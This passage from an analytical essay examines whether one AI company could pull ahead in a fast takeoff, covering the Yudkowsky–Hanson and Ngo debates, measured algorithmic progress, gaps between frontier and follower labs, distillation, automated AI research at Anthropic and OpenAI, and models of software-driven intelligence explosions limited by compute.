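Yudkowsky's list shows that a few well-connected AIs might outthink a much larger number of people. It is weaker evidence on whether one AI project could get ahead of the others, since their AIs would have the same advantages. That still depends on whether the project can keep its gains to itself.

### Will AI repeat the human jump?

Ngo and Yudkowsky (2021) debated in writing what the comparison between chimpanzees and humans implies for AI. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, had once been persuaded that because humans advanced explosively by evolutionary standards, AIs would too. He changed his mind after looking at the details. He argued that part of the human jump came from a sharp cultural shift, and that nothing like it will happen when developers train AI.

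Yudkowsky answered that AI has its own advantages, since a developer can run more and more of an AI and let the parts communicate closely, but nobody can join two brains together. Ngo replied that it was hard, at the time, to improve a trained neural network by giving it more computing power while it worked. That objection is now much weaker, because developers train models to reason for longer on harder problems.

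They also disagreed about thresholds. Yudkowsky thought that if human history contained a sudden threshold such as culture, AI's history would probably contain some surprising ones too. Ngo expected fewer, because people will be there to fill in whatever an AI can't do. An AI that can write code but can't plan a project is already useful with a human planner, so learning to plan makes it more useful rather than useful for the first time. Early humans had no such help, and Ngo suggested that they would have developed more gradually if they had been able to learn culture from another intelligent species.

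Yudkowsky accepted that people would fill the gaps in AI's abilities, and expected AI to have little effect on the economy until it no longer needed them. He thought the jump would come when AI could fill the last gap itself. Ngo's argument is therefore strong while people still contribute something essential, but it gives little reason to expect smooth progress afterwards.

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano objects that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing as chimpanzees, not for inventing things, which hardly helped them do either. Some fairly simple changes could therefore have made them much better at technology, but those changes had not been selected for. Once culture made invention valuable, selection could produce those changes quickly. AI developers look for useful abilities from the start, so Christiano expects them to find the easy improvements early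 and make steadier progress.

How well this works depends on what developers can measure. They can steadily improve an AI's programming ability if they have good tests of it. An ability that no test measures, such as choosing a fruitful research question, could stay neglected for years and then improve abruptly once somebody learned to train it. Christiano's argument makes a jump as large as the human one less likely but doesn't rule out smaller jumps.

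The cultural explanation only partly supports the expectation of a distributed takeoff. In a passage that Muehlhauser reproduces, Hanson says that sharing culture plausibly has a threshold effect, so humans could have beaten other primates without much better brains. But this also means that a small difference can let one group leave all the others behind if only that group can use it.

### What carries over to AI

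AI has already passed that threshold. A new language model has learned from much of what humanity has written, so it starts with the benefits of cumulative culture. Rival models learn from nearly the same text. But some knowledge is never written down. Yudkowsky told Ngo that real scientific skill passes from mentor to student in rare lineages, and that spending on universities produces little science without them. If so, a model that has read every paper may still lack something that its developers' best researchers know, and a company with good researchers could try to teach it privately to its own models.

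In Henrich's model, groups lose skills because people copy one another imperfectly. Copying a trained model's weights loses nothing, so the loss term *a* is zero and the knowledge survives even if only one copy remains. But exact copies don't vary, so the variation term *b* is also zero, and a million copies would be no better than the original. To improve, they have to do different things and pass on what works.

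A company can give copies of its model different tasks and train the next model on the best results. The company then has something like a collective brain, which Hanson's lone blacksmith did not. Its weakness is a lack of variety. Muthukrishna and Henrich warn that too much connection can leave everyone copying the same successful ideas, and copies of one model are likely to share many blind spots. Rival laboratories that train on different data or try different methods can find things that all the copies would miss.

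Even copies that read quickly have to choose what to read. If a thousand copies each send a ten-page report to all the others, every copy receives 9,990 pages. The company therefore needs a way to pick out the best reports, which Derex's students had but Fay's did not.

These differences affect the reasons for specialisation unevenly.

| Why people specialise | What happens with AI |
|---|---|
| Nobody lives long enough to learn every field | Mostly disappears, since one model can learn many fields and doesn't retire |
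| Learning is slow, and each person has to repeat it | Mostly disappears, since a developer pays for training once and then copies the result |
| Coordinating specialists takes time | Shrinks, which makes further specialisation more worthwhile in Becker and Murphy's model |
| Thinking uses scarce resources | Remains, since a large model uses computing power that other work could use |
| Experiments need time and equipment | Remains, since a copy can't know a result before somebody has run the test |
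| Some knowledge exists only in one place | Remains, since training data can't include what nobody has recorded |

Jones's burden-of-knowledge argument therefore gives much less reason to expect specialised AIs than specialised scientists. Small models may still be cheaper for some jobs, but that can change with the price of computing.

The remaining reasons have more to do with ownership than with how much one mind can learn. An AI that has read all of metallurgy doesn't know why a particular furnace cracked this morning. Its developer has to buy that information, send someone to look, or sell the AI to the company that runs the furnace.

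## Whether advances come in large steps, and how fast rivals catch up

A large discovery can put one project far ahead if rivals take a long time to obtain it. Researchers measure a discovery's size by how much computing power it saves. A method that does equally well with a tenth of the calculations is equivalent to having ten times as much computing power.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that better algorithms, including better choices of data, made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Developers' use of compute grew roughly ten-million-fold over about the same period. On a logarithmic scale, which treats every tenfold gain as equal, compute accounted for about three-fifths of the combined growth and algorithms for about two-fifths.

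### Two changes account for most of the gains

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which discoveries produced the 22,000-fold gain. They trained small language models, removed one improvement at a time and measured how much extra compute each model then needed to do equally well. Most improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the improvements they tested cut it by a factor of 7.9 together, less than the 21.7 they would get by multiplying the separate gains, because the improvements partly overlap. Adding rough estimates for better data and a few other changes brought the total to only about 76.

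Much of the missing gain appeared when they compared models of different sizes. Before the transformer, many language models used a network called an LSTM, which reads text one piece at a time. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. They extrapolated that switching from an LSTM to even an early transformer would cut the compute needed by a factor of 352 at 2023 training budgets.

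The other large change was in how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more data. Kaplan and colleagues advised in 2020 that most extra compute should go into bigger models, but in 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues showed that data should grow at the same rate as the model.

| Change | Gain in efficiency at 2023 budgets | Share of the gain on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to early transformer | 352 times | 72% |
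| Balancing data and model size | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All the smaller changes counted | 2.6 times | 12% |

Together these make about 3,360, which is still a factor of 6.5 short of 22,000. Even if many small improvements supplied all the rest, the two large changes would account for about 72 per cent of the total. This supports Yudkowsky's view that a few ideas can matter enormously. But the largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the figure of 352 is a long extrapolation, and Gundlach and colleagues warn that it depends heavily on how well LSTMs would have scaled.

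At 2017 budgets, the transformer was worth an estimated 77-fold increase in compute. The compute used for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, so if Google had kept the transformer secret, it might have gained a lead of about three years. This is an upper estimate, since rivals might have found the transformer or something like it themselves.

A second large step came in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason this way. Several other companies had reasoning models within months, so the step gave OpenAI only a short lead.

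### Why a large idea can look like steady progress

The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with the training budget, so one discovery can produce measured gains for years. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same design. Their efficiency rises by about 63 per cent a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary transformer.

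A smooth record of progress is weak evidence that every idea was small. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) quotes Katja Grace's finding, from a 2013 study of fields such as chess and physics simulation, that improvements "tend to be incremental". That may be true of those fields, but one large discovery and steadily growing budgets could have produced an equally smooth curve for language models.

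Developers with more compute also benefit more when an idea spreads. The algorithmic progress that Gundlach and colleagues counted may improve efficiency by a factor of only 20 for a developer limited to 10^16 calculations, but it improved efficiency by a factor of thousands for one with a leading compute budget in 2023. Google published the transformer for anyone to use, and the companies with the most compute gained the most from it.

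*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version of this with the formula

C = min(A, T) × T

Here C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If A and T are both 10, C is 100. Doubling A to 20 leaves C at 100, because the project lacks the compute to use the better algorithms. Doubling T as well raises C to 400. If AI development works this way, a secret breakthrough would help a project only as fast as it could obtain chips.

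The same paper suggests that developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were building ever larger models. If chips had been scarce, they might have looked for ideas that helped small models more. A shortage of compute might therefore slow progress less than the formula implies.

### Which predictions held up

By 2023, readers could check some of the predictions from the debate Hanson and Yudkowsky began in 2008. Yudkowsky had expected algorithms to matter far more than hardware, and guessed that a desktop computer from 2008 could run a mind about as capable as a person's. Hanson had argued that AI succeeds when cheaper hardware lets people apply old methods "more vigorously". Events were much closer to Hanson's view. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, succeeded largely because graphics chips let its makers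 train a much bigger network.

Hanson was less accurate about where an AI's knowledge would come from. He admired Cyc, a project whose staff entered facts about the world by hand, and expected serious AI projects to import its contents. Yudkowsky thought Cyc had almost no chance of working. Language models learned from ordinary text instead, and one fairly simple architecture handled translation, programming and much else, more than Hanson had expected.

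It is less clear that Yudkowsky predicted this. He later said that GPT-3 generalised more widely, with a simpler design, than even he had argued. In the debate, he said that perhaps ten insights, or even one or two, separated existing AI from human level, but a few insights could still have led to a complicated machine.

Readers also disagreed about what had improved the models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, attributed GPT-4's advance over GPT-3 to a hundred little things, which seems to fit Hanson's view. Others thought it came from far more compute, a lot of engineering and at most a couple of new ideas.

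One of them proposed a thought experiment in which someone sends either modern chips or modern research papers back to 2008, but not both. Measurements by Gundlach and colleagues suggest the chips would have helped more, since better algorithms help fairly little at small scale. But researchers with the papers would have known what to build, and could have raised the money for more hardware much sooner.

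### How far behind the followers are

A gap in months usually measures how long ago the leader was as good as the follower is now. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes this from how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. A follower that is six months behind and improves half as fast as the leader will need a year to reach that level, and the leader will have improved further by then.

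The leading companies are very close. In Epoch AI's data for spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 158.2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 156.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156.2. At 14 points a year, the spread is less than two months of progress, and smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. In *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), a review of the industry from about the same time, Second Thoughts considered the race between OpenAI and Anthropic too close to call and doubted that Google could keep pace. In November, Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counted three US champions at the frontier.

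Open-weight and Chinese models are further back. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model available and found the last date when no closed model was clearly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months, or six if the open model had to score higher, not just come close enough that the difference could be chance. Other estimates come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), whose results appear in *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026).

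| Comparison | When | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese and US models, general ability | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier, general ability | April 2026 | About 8 months | CAISI |
| Open and closed models, general ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test | Epoch AI |
| Open and closed models, cyber skills | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in most of 2025 | Clark |
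| Open and closed models, understanding furniture assembly from photographs | September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Open and closed models, cyber skills | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

News reports often give the gap as a percentage instead. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of 6 per cent for June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at around 3 per cent in October. Such figures depend on the tests used, and they can make a large difference look small. If one model answers 90 per cent of questions correctly and another 87 per cent, the second makes 30 per cent more mistakes.

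Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, shows how much the gap between rivals depends on the ability being measured. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), it beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI at building the visible parts of websites. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported much weaker results in hacking. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best US models reached step 28.5. In a test with 41 real software flaws, the best models gained full control of the target program in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 never did.

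Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) compares Kimi K3's strong results with a claim that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made ten weeks earlier, in May. He said China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Kimi K3's results were mostly from other kinds of test, so they don't show that he was wrong about hacking.

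The gap may also be growing again. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warned in November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation.

### What the published gaps leave out

Epoch AI gives two reasons why its four-month figure may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, probably because their makers tune them more to the public tests. And leading companies don't release all their best models. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) adds that closed models are generally more reliable and useful than open models with similar scores.

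Anthropic's Mythos was one such unreleased model. In spring 2026 the company's own engineers could use it, but outsiders could use it only for cybersecurity work, according to Second Thoughts. If a leader uses a model for three months before releasing it, a rival four months behind the public frontier is seven months behind the leader. The rival may also have an unreleased model, so the true gap could be larger or smaller than the public one.

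### How knowledge gets out

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) asks whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute can make up for the shortfall. They can invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods or learn from the leaders' models. Each route closes the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader.

Most ideas used to spread through publication. Leading US companies now publish much less, but Chinese companies still release papers and model weights. Some of their advances in architecture and training have become industry standards, according to *Two Loops* (2026) from USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China. USCC also says that Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, hosts over 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen. The leading companies can read the Chinese papers too, so followers that publish openly also help the companies they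 are trying to catch.

Knowing that an advance works can be enough for rivals to catch up, even without a full description of it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI showed that reasoning models worked, DeepSeek built R1 with perhaps a tenth of the compute OpenAI had used, though this comparison relies on Epoch AI's guess at OpenAI's figure.

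Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. The leaders have an advantage here because they pay more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch AI thinks the pay gap helps explain why most Chinese AI researchers who go to US institutions stay there.

Distillation gives followers their clearest advantage, because they can copy a rival's stronger model. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reports Anthropic's accusation that DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot used 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Epoch AI calculates that MiniMax alone may have collected 100 billion tokens, or pieces of text. It also calculates that about 4 billion are enough to teach another model much of what DeepSeek's R1 can do.

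How much ability distillation transfers depends on the size of the student model. R1 solved 79.8 per cent of the problems in a test based on AIME, an American mathematics competition. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6 per cent after training on R1's answers, and one with 1.5 billion solved 28.9 per cent. Epoch AI concludes that distillation might make a follower several times as efficient, but probably not ten times.

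Writers disagree about how much distillation contributed to Kimi K3. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* argues that it played a small part at most, and attributes the model's strength to Moonshot's own work on data, algorithms and training tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that the model's weak hacking results fit the accusation of distillation. That may be right, since safeguards on the public versions of US models would make examples of hacking harder to collect. But the results don't show how much distillation contributed, because Moonshot may instead have had less compute or trained less on hacking.

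Copying takes time even when it works. A follower that learned a leader's method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) also spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has not saved them most of the compute that research takes. To train a model to reason in long chains, a follower probably needs to run its own large-scale reinforcement learning as well as train on a rival model's answers.

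Leaders can slow the spread further by closing suspicious accounts, securing their weights and offering their best models only to selected customers. Restricting access this way costs them sales and works only until a rival offers something equally good, which may not take long with three companies so close together.

### Whether models can exchange what they know

Yudkowsky predicted in the debate that even two AIs with the same design would struggle to share what they had learned, because each would form its own concepts. This is partly right. Engineers can combine two models' abilities by averaging their weights, but normally only if both began as the same partly trained model. Averaging the weights of unrelated models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude, would not produce a useful model.

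Developers can also join different kinds of model. With some extra training, for instance, a language model can use what an image model has learned about pictures. Developers have had less reason to join two general language models, since both have been trained on much the same text. To pass knowledge between two such models, they usually train one on examples written by the other.

Methods move between projects much more easily than learned knowledge does. A rival can read about a better training method and apply it to its own model, as Hanson expected. It can't simply transfer what a competitor's model has learned into its own, so most exchanges of learned knowledge still require data, chips and time.

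### The inputs that don't spread

Ideas can spread to every developer at almost no cost, unlike chips, each of which can be in only one data centre at a time. Developing a leading model now costs billions of dollars, and Second Thoughts counts only five companies that have been able to spend that much: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI.

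Followers can come close to a leading model within months, using much less compute. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 in January 2026, close to the 150.0 of OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about one eleventh of the training compute, though its figure for GPT-5 is speculative. By the time Kimi K2.5 came out, OpenAI had released GPT-5.2, which scored 153.7.

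Chips come from an even smaller group of companies. Nvidia designs most of the chips that AI developers buy. The vast majority of factories that can make the most advanced chips are in Taiwan, and most of those belong to TSMC. These factories depend on ASML, a Dutch firm and the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. US export controls keep many of these chips and machines out of China.

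AI hardware is also in short supply. Second Thoughts reports that AI computing capacity doubles about every seven months, but that demand has grown faster, so rents have risen even for four-year-old chips. It also cites a forecast that AI will use most of the world's production of DRAM, a common type of memory chip, in 2026 and 69 per cent in 2027. A newcomer with a good idea must therefore outbid established companies for hardware. Spreading a training run over many small sites might help, though each site would still need chips.

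Success also tends to attract money and staff. OpenAI and Anthropic did well early, and the customers, investors and researchers they attracted helped them do well again. Second Thoughts points out that this happened before AI could do much to speed up its own development. So a few companies can pull ahead of most of the field through ordinary business advantages, without an intelligence explosion.

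### A handful of leaders

As of late 2026, three US companies lead the field, and public evidence suggests they are within a few months of one another. Gul describes a changing group of dozens of Chinese developers behind them, whose models are close enough for many everyday uses. A technology executive told Axios that cheaper models can handle many routine tasks for as little as one-fiftieth of the cost.

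The followers are less independent than their number suggests. They learn from the answers of the leaders' models and work on whatever the leaders have shown to be possible, so Second Thoughts expects that progress in China might slow if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down. If one leader stopped releasing its best models, followers would have less to copy and might fall further behind, even if their own research continued at the same pace.

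For a local takeoff, the gap to the nearest rival matters more than the gap to China or to open models. That rival is another company with billions of dollars, a large supply of chips and researchers from the same small pool. To leave that rival behind, the leader would need an advantage the rival could neither copy nor soon discover, or growth so fast that a lead of a few weeks was enough.

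## Whether automated AI research can speed up inside one company

Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the three leading companies, now delegate a large part of their research to AI. If this accelerates their progress, a lead of a few weeks could grow into a large one. That would happen only if most of the acceleration took place inside one company, and if its rivals, which are also automating their research, did not match it.

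### How much research AI does

Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The share had been under 1 per cent in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the estimate as a way for the public to follow how far AI is building its own successors.

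If Claude did its 26 per cent of the work instantly and nothing else changed, research would go 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because Claude may lead some work that nobody would otherwise have bothered to do.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete tasks from researchers without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent for inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

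Researchers choose what to delegate, so agents that complete 46 per cent of delegated tasks may be able to do much less than 46 per cent of all research. Failures also waste time. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour, and a failed attempt is worthless. Delegating then saves about 1.9 hours on average at a success rate of 79 per cent, 0.9 hours at 46 per cent and a quarter of an hour at 25 per cent. If checking took 45 minutes, delegating at a 25 per cent success rate would save no time on average.

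An earlier report in the same series, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), found that by mid-August the company's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of their own. But people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI expects that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' time and limit progress.

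Counting code is even less reliable. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment that tested judgement instead. At difficult points in real research sessions, Claude's choice of what to do next was at least as good as the human researcher's 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026.

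The nonprofit evaluator METR compares models by their time horizon. A model with a one-hour time horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that this horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks. Unlike many research problems, these tasks have answers that METR can check. Doubling the time horizon also doesn't double the speed of research if researchers are waiting for an experiment to finish.

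### Whether progress itself is faster

METR came closer to measuring the pace of progress by placing staff inside Anthropic for eleven weeks. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025.

The public version of METR's estimate relies on Anthropic's variant of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If so, Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before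 even without that help.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. That counts against one explanation in Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that an unusually large training run might have brought future progress forward. Todd also suggested that Anthropic had been behind on the index and was catching up, which remains possible. When METR included models from every developer, the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests.

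Outsiders can't check much of the evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, to avoid releasing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If Anthropic is right, it knows things about automated research that would help its rivals. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, had already warned that the public evidence depended almost entirely on what companies chose to release.

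Companies' public statements can also lag behind their private estimates. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below a twofold speedup, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

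The result surprised some close observers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Mowshowitz adds that the acceleration is much clearer when the data include Anthropic's unreleased models. A rival that watched only public models could therefore underestimate how fast Anthropic was moving.

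A doubled pace helps Anthropic pull ahead only if others have sped up less. If a leader improves at twice the old rate and a follower at 1.5 times, the follower falls behind each year by another six months of progress at the old rate, which would take it four months to make up at its new pace. If both double their pace, the leader's relative advantage need not change, and a follower that was six months behind is then three months behind.

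### An explosion driven by software alone

Better software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, which can then improve the software again. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask whether this loop could accelerate if AI did all AI research and the supply of chips stopped growing.

Whether automated AI research can speed up inside one company depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total amount of research doubles. If *r* is 1, doubling the total research doubles software efficiency, so the same chips can do research twice as fast. The next doubling of efficiency needs twice as much research, but the company does that research twice as fast, so it takes the same time as the last. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before, and if *r* is below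 1, each takes longer.

Researchers at Epoch AI had earlier estimated *r* at about 1.4 for image recognition and about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, on either side of the threshold. *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) used a central estimate of 1.2 for AI research as a whole, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

That range covers very different outcomes. In the table below, the first doubling after full automation takes a month and the number of chips stays fixed. A follower on the same curve starts two months after the leader and copies nothing from it.

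| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Time for a thousandfold improvement | Leader's software efficiency divided by follower's at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times as long | About 1,500 years | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 times as long | 25 months | 1.3 |
| 1 | The same | 10 months | 4 |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 6.3 months | 24 |
| 3.6 | 0.61 times as long | 2.5 months | 740 |

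At the central estimate of 1.2, the acceleration is mild, with each doubling taking only 11 per cent less time than the last, but a two-month head start still becomes a 24-fold difference in efficiency. The same threshold determines whether a head start grows in the equation for growing leads. A follower that could copy the leader's software within two months would do better than the last column shows.

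Davidson and Houlden's simulation limits how far software can improve, and varies that limit. It also varies how much full automation initially speeds up software progress, from 2 to 32 times, with a central estimate of 8. They estimate a probability of about 60 per cent that the explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20 per cent that it would fit more than ten years into the same period.

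These probabilities apply only after AI has taken over the research. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". An average over past fields is also weak evidence of how *r* might differ for a single company. The fields Epoch AI studied contained many groups that learned from one another, while a company working alone would have to make every discovery itself.

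In reality, the supply of chips is growing too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the computing power needed to run a model of a given ability falls about tenfold each year, while the computing power available to run models grows about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends could increase the AI research workforce 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent. If AI and people contributed equally at the start of a year, their total research effort would be about 13 times as large by the end. This could make progress very fast even with *r* below 1. But the estimate covers AI worldwide, and much of the growth comes from chips that other companies make, as in Hall's calculation.

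### When labour can't replace computing power

An AI company tests its ideas by training and running models, which requires chips that extra researchers don't supply. Suppose each test takes ten researcher-hours and 1,000 chip-hours. A company with 1,000 researcher-hours and 100,000 chip-hours a week can run 100 tests. If AI gives the company ten times as much research labour, it still has only enough chips for 100 tests a week, so 9,000 of its 10,000 researcher-hours go unused.

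Researchers can use some of the extra time to save computing power, for example by finding bugs before a run begins, dropping unpromising ideas sooner or designing smaller tests. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to measure how easily a firm can substitute between labour and computing power. The two are complements when σ is below 1, so a shortage of one limits what the firm can gain from the other. Above 1 they are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other.

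A standard formula gives research output as

[(*L*^ρ + *C*^ρ)/2]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here *L* is research labour and *C* is computing power for experiments. Both start at 1, and the formula gives them equal weight. At σ = 1, output is the square root of *L* × *C*. If only labour grows, output changes as follows.

| σ | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
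|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2.6 | 4.6 | 36 | No limit |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power. They used data on how the mix of the two at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed with their relative prices between 2014 and 2024. In their first specification σ was about 2.6, which would let an intelligence explosion continue without more chips.

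Whitfill and Wu's second specification assumes that a useful experiment has to be about as large as the leading models of its time. Those models grew over the decade, so each experiment became much more expensive. Under this assumption, σ came out close to zero, which would mean that no amount of AI labour could make up for a shortage of chips. They had only a few years of data from four companies, which is too little to choose between the two estimates.

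The choice between one project and many depends on whether small experiments show what will work at full size. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the model, which is some reason to doubt that they do. But developers often predict a large model's performance from a series of smaller ones, and more capable AI researchers might improve these predictions. They might also look for ideas that don't need such large tests.

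OpenAI reports that in August, security restrictions on its Astra model cut the number of chips used for one kind of training on Astra-class models by 59 per cent in a week. Researchers moved other models' work onto those chips, offsetting about 85 per cent of the drop, so they evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting for computing power.

### How much faster researchers must work

If AI has doubled the pace of progress while chips grew at their usual rate, it must have sped up research labour by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate to calculate how much more.

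The first step is to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more computing power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts annual growth at about 4.5-fold for training compute, 3-fold for training algorithms and 3-fold for improvements made after the main training run. Multiplied together, these give about 40-fold growth a year. Doubling the pace would fit two years' growth into one, which is about 1,640-fold. If training compute still grows only 4.5-fold, algorithms and later improvements must together contribute about 365-fold instead of 9-fold, or about 2.7 times their previous rate on a logarithmic scale. Cotra gets 2.5 to 3 times, and widens this to 2 to 3 because of uncertainty about the speed-up and how much of it comes from AI.

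Cotra then estimates how much more labour is needed to improve algorithms faster. She assumes that σ is 1 and that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, and a speed-up of two to three times takes four to nine times as much labour. She raises her guess to about ten times because a faster company uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that its internal models make them about 12 times as productive.

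Staff estimates are weak support, though. METR (2026) said in May that an earlier Anthropic survey revealed little about the level of risk, because of its small sample and its framing, and because people struggle to judge how much AI speeds them up. Other forecasters also disagree with Cotra about how much faster labour would have to be for a doubling. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses about five times as fast, and puts the AI Futures Project's figure at about eight. Anthropic had suggested something like 40.

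These figures reflect different guesses about how much computing power limits research. If labour only has to be five times as fast, the limit is fairly weak, whereas a figure of 40 implies a severe shortage of computing power. METR's result makes the most extreme version of the objection hard to believe, because AI labour couldn't have doubled the pace if σ were zero and there were too few chips. But the companies may have started with more computing power than their researchers could use well. AI would then help a great deal until it had used up the spare computing power, and much less afterwards.

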